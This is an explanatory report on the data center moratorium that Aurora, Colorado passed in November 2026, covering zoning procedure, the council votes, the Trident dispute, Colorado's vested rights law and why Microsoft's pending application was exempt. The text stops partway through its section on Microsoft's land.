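# Aurora, Colorado's pause on new data centers and the Microsoft project that went ahead

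## Aurora's data centers and how the city approves new ones

On 23 November 2026, the city council of Aurora, Colorado, paused new data centers through September 2027 (Harford, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*, 2026). Microsoft went ahead with its project near East 56th Avenue and the E-470 highway (Harford, *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations*, 2026). The pause did not cover the project because Microsoft had filed its application in October, according to city documents cited in The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026).

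A pause, or moratorium, is a local government's temporary halt on accepting, processing or approving one type of development. This report covers Aurora, Colorado, a suburb of Denver. Aurora, Illinois, had its own pause in 2025–26, and the two cities are easy to confuse, partly because Amy Wiles, the Colorado council member who led the push for limits, has looked to the Illinois city for ideas.

### What a data center is

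A data center houses computers called servers, which store data and run software for people elsewhere, and the equipment that powers and cools them. It can be a single room in a company's office or a site of several million square feet (Wilson, 2026, *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development*). Companies have used data centers for decades to keep websites online, process payments and stream video, but most people never have reason to think about them. Wiles told a listening session of roughly 80 people that she had only recently connected the cloud with data centers: "I guess I didn't realize that the 'cloud' isn't like a cloud."

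AI needs bigger data centers and much more electricity than older uses did, and often more water for cooling. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running at once, and answering users' requests afterwards takes still more computing. According to a federally funded study Wilson cites, data centers used 4.4% of the country's power in 2023, a share that could triple by 2028. The largest sites, built for cloud and AI companies, are called hyperscale data centers.

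Developers and regulators usually describe a data center's size by the most power it can draw at one time, in megawatts. A bill that failed in the Colorado legislature in 2026 would have treated anything with a peak need above 30 megawatts as a large load.

### Aurora and its data centers

Aurora, just east of Denver, is Colorado's third-largest city, with roughly 400,000 people. It has been growing east across open land around E-470 and south of Denver International Airport. Wiles represents a fast-growing eastern district that she considers ripe for data centers, according to Axios' *Aurora mulls data center limits*. CBRE Data Center Solutions, part of a large real estate firm, has said that Aurora and Colorado Springs attract developers because the cities have available land and power.

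Homebuilders want the same land as data center developers. Vantage Data Centers proposed a data center called Trident at 23001 East 48th Avenue, next to the Windler neighborhood, but gave up the site in November after months of opposition from residents.

At a town hall in June 2026, City Manager Jason Batchelor said that Aurora had nine data centers, the oldest from the 1990s, and five more at various stages of the city's development process. The local newspaper, Sentinel Colorado, named only one operator, QTS, in its account, so it is unclear whether Trident was among the five. Microsoft did not file until four months after the town hall.

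These counts are rough. Wilson gives about 60 data centers for the whole state and about 50 for Denver alone. With Aurora's nine, that would leave almost none for the rest of Colorado. Differences in what counts as a data center probably explain some of this. Officials in Jefferson County, west of Denver, found that their zoning policy did not clearly define the term, and a council member in Woodland Park worried that a rule written too broadly would cover a supermarket's server room.

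The QTS campus is much larger than most of the nine data centers. Wilson says QTS is the largest data center operator in the world, and its Aurora campus is the only hyperscale site in Colorado. An expansion was under construction in August 2026. Sentinel Colorado gives the address as 1160 Gun Club Road and the capacity as 160 megawatts, more than five times the threshold in the failed state bill.

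The Center Square's *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers* describes a campus under construction on 80 acres at the city's eastern edge, with more than 177 megawatts planned. It doesn't name the operator. The description fits QTS, though Axios put the QTS campus at 65 acres. The figures may differ because one covers what the company has built and the other what it plans to build, but neither report explains the difference.

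### Where the zoning code allows them

Aurora's zoning code, the Unified Development Ordinance, divides the city's land into districts and sets what an owner may do in each. The City of Aurora's *Use Regulations* list these rules in a table with a row for every type of use. A "P" means the use is permitted by right, so an owner who meets the written standards may build. A "C" marks a conditional use, which the district allows only after public hearings and a specific approval. A blank cell means the district does not allow the use.

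Aurora's zoning table allows data centers by right in five districts and with conditional approval in two. In June, Sentinel Colorado described the by-right areas as industrial land, airport districts and "mixed-use office-industrial" land, with conditional approval available in certain other mixed-use districts. The City of Aurora's *Zone Districts* gives the office district's official name as Mixed-Use Office/Institutional. Residential districts do not allow data centers. On land with planned-development zoning, the permitted uses come from a master plan that the city approved along with the zoning.

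A setback is a required minimum distance between a building and something else, which in this dispute is land zoned for homes. Aurora already had setbacks for other uses. An April 2024 copy of the City of Aurora's *Commercial and Industrial Uses* bars heavy manufacturing within a quarter mile of a single-family home and bulk commodity storage within half a mile of any residence. It has no entry for data centers. An owner of industrial land across the road from a subdivision could therefore propose a data center without meeting any distance rule written for data centers. In August 2026, council members were still debating whether to add such a rule.

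### From application to approval

A developer with a suitable site submits a site plan, the detailed drawing and application that the city must approve before building starts. If the land must also be divided into legal lots, the developer files a subdivision plat, a map of those lots. Under the City of Aurora's *Zoning and Subdivision Procedures*, the city can process related applications at the same time, but no approval becomes final until all of them are approved.

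The planning director first checks whether the application is complete and has ten days to tell the applicant what is missing. Staff cannot begin reviewing the proposal against the code until the application is complete. Within ten days of receiving an application, the city must also mail notice to the owners of abutting property and to registered neighborhood groups within a mile.

The review may include an early neighborhood meeting, where the developer presents the proposed uses, the buildings' size and height, and the site layout. For application types listed in the code, a registered neighborhood group can require a meeting by asking for one. The director can also call for one after significant public comment or if a project seems likely to be controversial.

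Who then decides on an application depends on its type. The Planning and Zoning Commission in the table below consists of seven unpaid residents whom the council appoints.

| Application | Who decides | The council's part |
|---|---|---|
| Site plan | Planning director | Can hear an appeal or call up the decision |
| Subdivision plat | Planning director | Can hear an appeal or call up the decision |
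| Conditional use | Planning and Zoning Commission, after a public hearing | Can hear an appeal or call up the decision |
| Change to the zoning map or the code | City council, after a public hearing | Makes the decision itself |

On land where data centers are allowed by right, one can be approved without a vote by elected officials. The director checks the proposal against the code and can attach conditions that bring it into compliance. If a project is unusually complex or could seriously affect the surrounding neighborhoods, the director may refer the decision to the commission, which holds a public hearing but must apply the same criteria.

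The code gives the decision on conditional uses to the commission, and a case reaches the council in one of two ways. Sentinel Colorado wrote that the council gets the ultimate decision, which is only partly true.

Only the applicant or the owner of an adjacent property can appeal the decision. They must file within ten days and state which regulation the city applied incorrectly. Before the decision takes effect, a council member can also move to bring the case before the full council, which is known as a call-up. If the motion passes, the council can approve the project, change its terms, reverse the decision or send it back to the commission. Other residents can't appeal and would need to persuade a council member to call up the case.

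Even then, the council has to judge the project by the criteria already in the code. It has much more freedom when it changes the code itself, because it has the final vote on any amendment and the commission can only recommend. This is why the 2026 debate in Aurora was mostly about new rules rather than whether the council should reject a particular building.

After the city approves a site plan, the developer still needs approval of construction drawings and drainage plans, then a building permit, and finally a certificate of occupancy before anyone can use the building. An approved site plan normally expires after five years if the city has not issued a building permit for the main building.

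Projects must also pass a separate water review, in which Aurora Water, the city's utility, compares a project's total water use with the amount it would lose to evaporation. Shonnie Cline, the utility's deputy director, told Cole in *As Drought Deepens, Colorado Still Has No Rules For Data Center Water* that the city built this framework in 2023 and put it into city code in 2025. New facilities that rely on evaporative cooling, which continually consumes water, cannot pass. QTS qualified because its campus cools its servers another way.

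Outside Colorado, AI Now Institute's *Establish Application Process for Large-Quantity Water Users* presents the rule as a strong example for other cities. It describes a slightly less strict rule than Cline does, in which industries whose water use exceeds certain thresholds cannot build unless they take measures to use water sustainably.

### What the city does not control

Electricity is the largest gap in the city's authority. Xcel Energy, a private utility regulated by the state's Public Utilities Commission, supplies Aurora's data centers from its Colorado grid. The city has no authority over the energy effects of a data center, according to Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six month data center ban*. The council can decide which land is open to data centers and set limits on water and noise, but it does not decide how Xcel generates the power or what it charges.

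The state also regulates air pollution. Many data centers keep diesel generators for outages, and the Colorado Air Quality Control Commission enforces the rules on the generators' exhaust. The city regulates noise and holds data centers to the same limits as other businesses, with allowances that vary by zone and time of day. Before the pause, city staff evaluated noise levels when someone complained.

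In 2026, state lawmakers considered two bills that could have settled some of these questions for every city. One would have required large data centers to seek renewable power, and a competing bill, backed by the industry, offered sales tax exemptions. Both failed in the last days of the session. Denver then adopted a one-year pause in May, and several counties and smaller towns adopted pauses of different lengths.

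### How the council votes

Aurora's council has ten members, six elected by ward and four by the whole city. The mayor, Mike Coffman, presides and breaks ties. In August 2026 the council split five to five on Wiles's proposal for a pause, and Coffman's vote defeated it, 6–5.

The mayor seems to vote even when there is no tie to break. The council passed a narrower resolution the same night by 7–4, according to Sentinel Colorado. That also makes eleven votes, one more than the council has members, so Coffman's vote appears to have counted there as well. His vote did not change that result, but the pause would have passed if a single member had switched sides.

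## How the council came to pass a pause it had rejected

In August 2026, the council rejected a pause 6–5, with Coffman casting the deciding vote. By October he was asking the council to adopt one. The council still rejected a pause on 26 October, even though his switch would have been enough to reverse the August result, and another attempt failed on 9 November. The pause passed on 23 November, as Vantage gave up the Trident site.

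### The two resolutions of 10 August

Wiles began researching data centers in June, when she toured the QTS campus in her district. She told Axios she expected the discussion to move toward possible rule changes by the end of the summer. Denver already had its pause by then, and Jefferson County had approved a ten-month pause.

On 10 August, the council spent two hours debating resolutions from Wiles and Curtis Gardner. Wiles wanted to stop new data center applications and restrict where companies could build. Her resolution also called for setbacks, landscape buffers and special or conditional use permits. Gardner offered his as an alternative without a pause. It called for a ban on evaporative cooling, and for setbacks and buffers in certain areas, such as mixed-use developments. The city manager had until 14 September to bring back these rules and any others he recommended.

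Sentinel Colorado wrote that Wiles's resolution would also have prohibited closed-loop cooling. This is probably a mistake for evaporative cooling, since the council was trying to move data centers toward closed-loop systems.

| | Wiles's resolution, with a pause | Gardner's resolution, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Alison Coombs, Alli Jackson, Ruben Medina, Amy Wiles | For | Against |
| Gianina Horton | For | For |
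| Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Curtis Gardner, Stephanie Hancock, Angela Lawson | Against | For |
| Mayor Mike Coffman | Against | For |
| Result | Failed, 6–5 | Passed, 7–4 |

Horton's votes are inferred from Sentinel Colorado's lists of who opposed each resolution. She is the only council member on neither list.

Coffman said he chose Gardner's resolution because of its timeline, which Sentinel Colorado gives as 30 days in one place and 35 in another. Other opponents of Wiles's resolution cited the revenue data centers bring the city and did not want to drive businesses away. Wiles said her proposal was not anti-business. She later told The Center Square that a pause would have given the council time to research best practices and listen to residents before it wrote rules.

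Reports differ on how long her pause would have lasted. Denver7 and The Center Square say six months. According to Sentinel Colorado, Wiles's pause was indefinite, and a separate plan for a six-month pause came off the agenda at the start of the meeting. Sentinel Colorado is more likely to be right, because its account explains where the six-month figure came from. The Center Square's description also closely resembles Denver7's, so it may not be independent. Some residents who spoke that night praised the six-month pause, which was no longer up for a vote.

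Later in August, the council began drafting the rules that Gardner's resolution called for. Members disagreed about whether large and small data centers should meet the same standards, and Coffman argued for separate standards, according to Denver7's *Aurora city council takes first steps toward data center regulations*. City Manager Jason Batchelor expected a final vote in late September or early October. Wiles told The Center Square that she expected the council majority to favor large businesses over residents' concerns.

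### The Trident dispute

Before the council finished the rules, residents came to it about Trident. Vantage planned two two-story buildings there, totaling about 860,000 square feet on a 108-acre lot, according to Baxtel's *Vantage*, an entry in an online directory of data centers. If each building's two floors are the same size, the buildings would cover about ten acres. Baxtel lists 2028 as the planned year for the first building. It also lists a Vantage expansion about half a mile away, so the company may have planned more than the two buildings. The site plan was still in city review in October 2026.

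Residents of Windler and nearby Green Valley Ranch organized against the project, and opponents formed a nonprofit called Join Unite. At the end of September they voiced their anger to the council. One speaker, quoted by Harford (2026) in *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents*, reminded council members that they too would retire one day and hoped they would not then be "betrayed by developers and government officials."

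The council had little direct control over Trident, because the planning director decides on site plans under the criteria already in the code. Opponents therefore had good reason to ask for different rules.

It's unclear whether either of the August resolutions would have helped them. Gardner's rules exempted data centers already in the development process, and Wiles's pause covered only new applications. If Vantage had applied before August, Trident could have gone ahead under either resolution.

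### Coffman changes his position

By 5 October, Coffman wanted to stop Trident itself. Harford's *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project* (2026) reports that he said he would do so "regardless of the litigation risk" from the developer. This went further than the August resolutions, because Vantage's application was already under review and the company might have sued.

Coffman most likely changed his position because of the backlash over Trident, since he switched about a week after residents protested at the council. His reason for preferring Gardner's resolution had also weakened. He had wanted rules quickly, but in late October, more than five weeks after the city manager's deadline, he was still urging the council not to delay them. This slow progress may have influenced him, though he doesn't seem to have given it as a reason for switching.

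On 15 October, Mayor Coffman called a special meeting to reconsider a pause, according to Harford's *Mayor Coffman calls for special meeting to reconsider Aurora data center moratorium* (2026). He canceled the meeting four days later. "Without their votes, the passage of an indefinite data center moratorium is unlikely," he said in Harford's *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes* (2026). It's unclear whose votes he meant.

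The August result makes the shortage of votes hard to explain. Five members had supported Wiles's pause, and with Coffman on their side they would have won 6–5. One of the five may have changed position or been unable to attend. The October proposal may also have needed more than a simple majority, as emergency measures do in many cities. In that case, it must have taken a different legal form from Wiles's August proposal, which Denver7 also described as an emergency resolution and which was decided by one vote.

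### Vantage asks for more time

By 22 October, Vantage was looking for another site. It asked the city to hold off on the pause and the new rules in the meantime, as Harford (2026) reported in *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium*. Coffman refused to support delaying either. He wanted an indefinite pause and rules to ensure that "we never have another Trident situation again."

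Vantage's request makes most sense if the company hoped to stay in Aurora. A new site would have needed a new site plan, which a pause on new applications could have kept Vantage from filing. So a pause might have given the company a reason to keep the site residents wanted it to leave, where it already had an application under review.

On 26 October the council rejected a pause, and residents called out "shame." Harford's *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'* (2026) reports that Gary Zimmerman told the members, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us," and his neighbors cheered.

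### The tax-incentive ban and another failed attempt

By 6 November, Coffman was again seeking a pause on new data centers, amid calls for new rules and a ban on tax breaks. Vantage had asked two weeks earlier for time to find another site, but Harford (2026), in *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs*, quoted Mark Freeman, apparently speaking for the company, as saying, "No decision has been made to relocate the project."

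On 9 November, another attempt at a pause failed, but the council advanced a ban on tax incentives for data centers. Coombs pointed out that the council could already vote on every sales and use tax incentive, according to Harford's *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances* (2026). If so, the ban would give the council no new power to refuse incentives, but would commit it to refusing them all, at least until a later council repealed the ban. The vote did not finally adopt the ban, and it's unclear whether the council has adopted it since.

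The five members who had opposed Wiles in August appear to have remained central to the dispute. Sentinel Colorado indexed its reports of 26 October, 6 November and 9 November under the names of Andrews, Bergan, Gardner, Hancock and Lawson. The index entries don't show how the five voted, and they may not have voted together each time.

### The pause passes

A new pause was heading for a vote by 18 November, along with what Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026) called a "Trident relocation rule." The name suggests that the rule concerned moving the project to another site, perhaps by letting Vantage apply there despite the pause. If so, it would have addressed the company's likely reason for asking the city to wait. Sentinel Colorado still quoted Freeman as saying that Vantage had not decided to relocate.

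The council passed the pause five days later, with an end date in September 2027. By then Coffman was treating the fight over Trident as finished. "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed," he said in Harford's report that evening, apparently to the residents.

News of Vantage's withdrawal broke around the same time. The Denver Focal's *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026), a rewrite of other reporting, credited the news to the television station 9News. Harford later attributed the withdrawal to community concerns about nearby neighborhoods.

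Vantage gave up the site but may not have abandoned the project. The Denver Focal wrote in another article that the company had agreed to relocate Trident, but did not say where. Tara Miller, a member of Join Unite, also said Vantage had "decided to move." Dan Bergander, another member, said the news "took the stress off us." The members then learned that Microsoft had filed its own application in October.

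### What moved the votes

The four attempts took place under different conditions, some of which are uncertain.

| Date | Length of the pause | Coffman | Vantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Indefinite, according to Sentinel Colorado | Against | Not yet central to the debate | Failed, 6–5 |
| 26 October | Probably indefinite | For | Looking for another site | Failed |
| 9 November | Unclear | For | No decision to move | Failed |
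| 23 November | Through September 2027 | For | Leaving the site | Passed |

Coffman is the only person who clearly switched, and he did so well before the pause passed. His switch can't explain why a pause failed on 9 November and passed two weeks later. If the same number of votes was needed both times, at least one other member must have changed sides or returned after an absence, but it's unclear who.

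Having an end date may have helped the pause pass. In October Coffman was asking for an indefinite pause, which would have left companies not knowing when they could apply again. Some members had opposed Wiles's resolution because they worried about driving businesses away, and a pause of about ten months was easier to reconcile with that concern. However, it is unclear how long the pause that failed on 9 November would have lasted, so it may also have had an end date.

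Vantage's exit probably made the vote easier too. While Trident was under review, adopting a pause to stop it risked a lawsuit, as Coffman had acknowledged. Once Vantage was leaving, members could support a pause on future data centers with less fear of being sued. The timing of Sentinel Colorado's reports fits this explanation. Its story about the October rejection appeared shortly before midnight, while its story about the passage appeared before 7:30 p.m. on 23 November. The November debate may have been shorter, although the order of the agenda could also explain the difference.

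But the pause was already on its way to a vote on 18 November, when Vantage was saying publicly that it had not decided to move. Some council members may have been ready to support it whatever the company did. The expected vote may also have influenced Vantage, which a month earlier had asked the city to delay a pause and failed to persuade Coffman.

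## What the pause stops, which projects it exempts and why

The pause stops companies from starting new data center projects in most of Aurora through September 2027. Microsoft's project continued because the company had already applied, and Trident would probably have continued too if Vantage had kept its site. This is largely because Colorado law generally requires a city to judge an application by the rules in force when the developer submitted it.

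### What the pause stops

The pause probably takes effect when a developer applies to build a new data center. The Denver Focal describes it more broadly, as a pause on data center construction, but that would have halted work on projects the city had already approved, which state law mostly forbids.

A city can pause permits by refusing to accept, review or approve applications. In 2019, Aurora drafted a pause on oil and gas permits that would have done all three. The City of Aurora, Colorado's *A Bill for an Ordinance* (2019) covered the "acceptance, processing or approval" of applications to build or expand wells and pipelines.

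If the data center pause has the same wording, it must also exempt applications already filed, because otherwise staff would have had to stop reviewing Microsoft's application. The council may instead have paused only new applications, as Wiles proposed in August. Microsoft's project could continue either way, but the wording matters to a developer who had filed only part of what the city requires, such as a subdivision plat without a site plan.

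The pause seems to have started almost immediately. *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Microsoft applied just before the pause took effect. Even a few weeks' delay would have given other developers time to apply.

It's unclear how the pause defines a data center. Aurora's zoning table already lists data centers as a use, so the council could have paused that use without writing a new definition. The council could also have exempted small sites, in line with Coffman's call for separate standards by size, but there is no sign that it did.

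The council could presumably vote to extend the pause or end it early. Ending it early would make sense if the council finished its new rules before September. But the city was already late with the rules it ordered in August, so a request for an extension may be more likely. Supporters would then need to secure enough votes again.

### Which projects can continue

| Project | Can it continue during the pause? | Basis |
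|---|---|---|
| Operating data center | Yes | The pause covers new data centers |
| Expansion of an operating site | Yes if already approved, otherwise unclear | State law protects approved plans |
| Approved but unfinished data center | Almost certainly | State law protects approved plans |
| Application filed before the pause | Yes, at least in Microsoft's case | City review of the project continued |
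| New data center in an exempt area | Possibly | The pause reportedly covers "most of the city" |
| Small new data center | Unclear | No known size limit |

The exemption for filed applications could cover several projects besides Microsoft's, since the city already had five data centers in its development process in June. Some of the five may not have had complete applications yet, and a company that had only discussed a site with city staff would probably have to wait.

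It is hardest to tell whether the pause covers expansions of existing data centers. QTS already had an expansion under construction in August. The city must have approved it, so the pause should not affect it, but another building on the same campus would need its own approval. Aurora's 2019 oil and gas draft explicitly covered expansions, and the council may have done the same for data centers. If it did not, companies already in the city could keep growing while new ones waited.

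Only one outlet, Focal News, suggests that the pause exempts part of the city. It wrote that the council had paused new data centers "across most of the city" and, in the same article, that it had paused "most new data center developments." It doesn't say which areas or developments were exempt. Focal News rewrites other outlets' reporting, so "most" could be a loose reference to Microsoft's exemption. It could also mean that the council left a particular area open, most likely because of the Trident relocation rule.

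### The Trident relocation rule

The relocation rule that went to the council with the pause would probably have let Vantage apply for another site. The company would have needed it because state law ties a development application to a specific parcel, so its application for 23001 East 48th Avenue gave it no protection anywhere else.

The new site may be near Powhaton Road, in eastern Aurora. Sentinel Colorado tagged its 18 November report on the rule with Powhaton Road, Windler and Green Valley Ranch, but didn't use the Powhaton Road tag on its reports of 23 November or 1 December. This is weak evidence, since the road could have come up for another reason.

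It's unclear whether the council adopted the rule, and therefore whether Vantage can refile elsewhere in Aurora before the pause ends. Vantage gave up its old site around the time of the vote, which suggests that it can. If the pause applied to Vantage everywhere in the city, leaving the site would have meant waiting until October 2027 to file again, and the company had planned its first building for 2028. But Vantage may have decided to wait or to look outside Aurora.

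Wiles seems to have a similar arrangement in mind for Microsoft. Two weeks after the pause passed, she told Focal News she hoped the city could find the company space a little further from Windler. Moving the project would also require a new application, so the council would have to create a way to allow relocations during the pause if it doesn't already have one.

Vantage would take a risk by formally withdrawing its old application before securing a new site. If it later returned to East 48th Avenue, the city could treat its next filing as new, and the pause would apply.

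### The regulations adopted around the pause

The council passed some regulations as well as the pause, judging by Harford's 1 December headline, which refers to a "new Aurora moratorium and regulations." It's less clear which ones, because the rules members had been discussing since August were at different stages.

The ban on evaporative cooling was the furthest along. Denver7 reported in late August that the council would vote on it at its next meeting, so the ban could have taken effect well before the pause. It would have changed little, since the city's water review already kept out new data centers that rely on evaporative cooling.

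Focal News wrote on 7 December that the pause had cleared the way for the council to consider setbacks, vibration limits and standards for low-frequency noise. The council had therefore not yet adopted these rules, although it had asked for setbacks in August. It was due to consider a proposed 750-foot setback on the night of 7 December. The ban on tax incentives that the council advanced on 9 November may be among the new regulations, but it concerns what the city offers a developer and would not change what a company may build.

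The new rules probably don't apply to the exempt projects, because the August resolution excluded data centers already in the development process. State law has much the same effect for any project with a complete application on file, but a project could be in the city's development process before its developer has filed a complete application.

Each rule has its own adoption date, so an application filed in October would have to comply with a rule the council adopted in September, but generally not with one adopted in November. Exempt projects must still meet the city's older rules, including its noise limits and water review.

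### Why cities usually spare filed applications

By the time a developer files a site plan, it has usually bought or optioned the land and paid engineers and architects to design for the current rules. Changing those rules during the review can make much of that work worthless, and other companies may then hesitate to invest in the city. Exempting filed applications also makes a pause easier to pass, since council members who worry about driving businesses away can support it without stopping a project already under review.

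A long public debate warns developers that a pause may be coming. Aurora's council debated one for more than three months before passing it, which gave any company that was nearly ready to apply good reason to hurry. A city can reduce this problem by adopting a pause quickly and writing the permanent rules afterwards. Wiles's August proposal would have done this, and it would have been in force when Microsoft filed in October.

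Colorado cities have less choice in the matter than this suggests, because the legislature has already decided much of it.

### Colorado's vested rights law

Vested rights protect a landowner from rule changes made after a certain point in the approval process. Colorado's law on them, Article 68 of Title 24 of the Colorado Revised Statutes (C.R.S.), took effect in 1988. It applies to every city and county, including home-rule cities, which govern themselves under their own charters. The legislature added section 102.5, on pending applications, in 1999.

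| Stage of the project | What the developer is entitled to | When the city can apply a new rule anyway |
|---|---|---|
| No complete application | Nothing under this law | At any time |
| Complete application filed | A decision under the rules in force at filing | When immediately necessary for public health and safety |
| Plan approved and rights vested | Permission to build as approved, normally for three years | With the landowner's consent, after the discovery of a serious hazard, or by paying compensation |

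Filing does not give a developer the right to build. The city can still reject the project, but only under the old rules.

#### Which rules govern a pending application

Under *§ 24-68-102.5* of the Colorado Revised Statutes (2026), an application and the city's decision on it are "governed only by" the laws and regulations in effect when the developer submitted the application. These include the city's general zoning and any rules it had already adopted for that parcel.

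A pause is itself a new regulation, so a city that used one to hold up an earlier application would be applying a regulation that didn't exist when the developer filed. That is hard to reconcile with the word "only" in the rule. However, the provision that sets out the rule doesn't mention moratoriums, and a city could argue that a pause merely delays its decision without changing the standards for it. This argument has some basis, since the legislature specifically prohibited moratoriums in the section on approved projects.

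This helps explain why Coffman saw a risk of litigation in stopping Trident. A pause that delayed Vantage's pending site plan would have relied on the weaker side of this argument or on the health and safety exception.

#### What counts as an application

*C.R.S. Section 24-68-102* defines an application as a "substantially complete" one that the developer has submitted in line with the city's requirements. A preliminary meeting or a half-finished form would not be enough. The submission date counts even if staff begin their review later. If a city reviews projects in several stages, the date of the original first-stage application counts, so a developer can keep that date even when filing later documents after a rule change.

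The application must also be for a "site specific development plan," which describes with reasonable certainty the type and intensity of use for particular parcels. It can be a conditional use plan, a development agreement or a subdivision plat, among others. The definition excludes variances, certain sketch plans, final architectural plans, utility filings and final construction drawings.

A subdivision plat protects a project less than its inclusion on the list suggests, because a plat that only divides land into lots might not show that the owner intends to build a data center, or how large it would be. *C.R.S. Section 24-68-103* also requires each local government to identify which of its plan approvals create vested rights, so the effect of a plat or site plan in Aurora depends partly on which approvals the city has designated.

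The main rule on pending applications has not changed since 1999, according to the legislative history published with the 2026 text. The legislature amended the definitions in 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 amendment added that development includes redevelopment. Neither amendment changed the definition of an application, according to the history in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *§ 24-68-102* (2026).

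#### The exception for public health and safety

Section 102.5 lets a local government apply a new rule to pending applications in urgent cases. The code of Alamosa, a small city in southern Colorado, has a similar provision. It allows the council to adopt a rule "when necessary for the immediate preservation of public health and safety" and enforce it against pending applications, according to Zoneomics' copy of the code, *VESTED PROPERTY RIGHTS*.

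Aurora could try to use this exception against a filed data center application, since residents' concerns about diesel exhaust and noise are at least about health. But the "immediate" requirement would be difficult to meet, because data centers have operated in Aurora since the 1990s, the council rejected a pause three times in 2026, and a proposed building still in review produces no exhaust or noise. The city would also have to explain why one more data center was an emergency when it was letting nine others operate.

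The exception looks more useful for a narrow rule than for a pause. For example, if the city found that a certain type of generator was dangerous, it could require pending projects to use a different one. The projects could go ahead once they complied.

#### Approved projects

A developer's position is much stronger after approval. Under *C.R.S. Section 24-68-105*, a vested right prevents a city from taking any zoning or land use action, explicitly including a moratorium, that would block or delay the project. The section also covers initiated measures, so residents could not get around it by putting a ban on the ballot.

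The city can impose a new rule on an approved project without paying compensation only if the landowner consents or the rule addresses a hazard at or near the site. The hazard must seriously threaten public health and safety, and it must be one that nobody could reasonably have discovered before approval. Otherwise the city has to compensate the landowner, with interest, for costs incurred after approval, such as site preparation, financing fees and architects' and lawyers' bills, but not for any fall in the land's value. These costs could be very large for a hyperscale data center once construction was under way.

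Approved data centers must still follow general building, fire, plumbing, electrical and mechanical codes, including changes made after approval. If the council tightened the fire code for every building in Aurora, the change would apply to an approved data center, but a new setback requirement for data centers would not.

This protection normally lasts three years. *C.R.S. Section 24-68-104* allows a city to agree to a longer period for large or phased projects, and such agreements are subject to referendum. In Aurora, an approved site plan normally stays valid for five years without a building permit, so a slow project's plan could still be valid after its state protection expired, unless the city had agreed to extend that protection.

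### The city's reasons and the legal ones

The city said it paused new applications to gain time to write rules. That doesn't explain why it exempted applications already filed. A developer whose application is in review can build under the old rules just as a new applicant could without the pause, and may do so sooner.

The closest thing to an official explanation for the exemption dates from August, when the council limited its planned regulations to future projects. Gardner, who sponsored that resolution, told Sentinel Colorado that he wanted "appropriate safeguards, both for residents and businesses that operate within the city." He was talking about fairness to businesses in general, not about a pause. In the remarks the newspaper published, he did not say that state law required the exemption.

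The Denver Focal's own explanation is that the Microsoft project could go ahead because the date processing began put it "already in the pipeline." State law instead uses the date the developer submitted a substantially complete application.

The legal explanation is probably the more important. Coffman had been willing to risk a lawsuit over Trident, but the council did not pass a pause until Vantage was leaving, and Microsoft's review continued afterwards. Wiles, who had pushed hardest for limits, talked about persuading Microsoft to move and finding a compromise. This suggests that members believed they could not simply stop the project. They may also have thought it unfair to stop a company that had followed the rules, which would lead to the same exemption.

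### How Denver and Aurora, Illinois, designed their pauses

Both of these cities adopted their pauses before Aurora did, and they treated unfinished projects differently.

| | Aurora, Colorado | Denver | Aurora, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | November 2026 | May 2026 | September 2025 |
| Length | About ten months | One year | 180 days, with one possible 30-day extension |
| Covers | New data centers in most of the city | New data centers in the whole city | New and expanded data centers and warehouses |
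| Projects spared | Applications already filed, at least Microsoft's | Projects with permits | Completed applications filed before the start date |

Denver stopped projects at a later stage than Aurora did. Its council voted unanimously to stop accepting, processing and approving zoning permits, site development plans and related amendments, as Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers*. Projects that already had permits could continue, and the pause did not apply to facilities used mainly for telecommunications.

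Denver's pause let the data center company CoreSite finish the building it had under construction in the Elyria-Swansea neighborhood but blocked two more it had planned on the same campus, according to Bhakta (2026), in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*. Under a pause like Aurora's, CoreSite might have been able to build those two by filing for them before the vote.

Denver's pause may conflict with state law in some cases. Section 102.5 applies to Denver too, so a developer with a complete application on file before the pause could argue that the city had to keep reviewing it under the old rules. It's unclear whether CoreSite had filed for its other two buildings. If it hadn't, it had no such argument and Denver could block them.

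Aurora, Illinois, is not subject to Colorado law. Its council voted 10–1 to stop accepting or approving applications for data centers and warehouses, including expansions, according to The Real Deal's *Aurora hits pause on data centers amid noise pollution complaints* (2025). That description doesn't mention processing, so staff could apparently keep reviewing an application while the city withheld final approval. A developer would lose less time than under a complete halt, but would not know which rules the finished project had to meet.

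The Voice's *Aurora City Council approves six-month data center moratorium* lists completed applications filed before the start date, routine maintenance and government emergency facilities among the exemptions from the hold on approvals. The hold would therefore have mainly affected developers whose applications were incomplete when it began.

The Illinois city also tied its pause closely to writing rules. Staff had to report to council committees within three months, and their tasks included defining a data center if the city needed a definition. Before the final vote, the city used its one extension to give the council more time, according to the City of Aurora, Illinois' *City Council Approves Regulations on Data Centers*. The original 180 days ran out on 24 March 2026, and the City of Aurora, Illinois' *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations* gives 25 March as the date the council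 adopted the rules and the pause ended, so the city needed only one day of the extension.

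## What Microsoft has filed and whether new rules can reach it

Microsoft applied in October 2026 to build a data center on land it had owned for more than four years. New data center rules probably can't apply to anything that application covers, but they could still apply to buildings it leaves out. It's unclear how much the application covers, because reports of the project's size differ almost fourfold.

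### The land

The site is on the east side of E-470, north of East 56th Avenue and near Denver International Airport. CoStar News' *Microsoft's Big Denver Land Deal Is Latest Sign of Tech Industry Push* (2022) reported that Microsoft bought about 260 acres. Bisnow's *Available Land, Plentiful Power Drawing Data Center Developers To Metro Denver* gives 264 acres and a price of more than $64 million, or roughly $240,000 an acre. The purchase was probably in February 2022, since Bisnow gives the month without a year and CoStar News reported the deal on 31 March 2022.

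According to Baxtel's *Microsoft*, the developer LC Fulenwider sold the land, which lies directly south of an industrial park called Denali Logistics Park.

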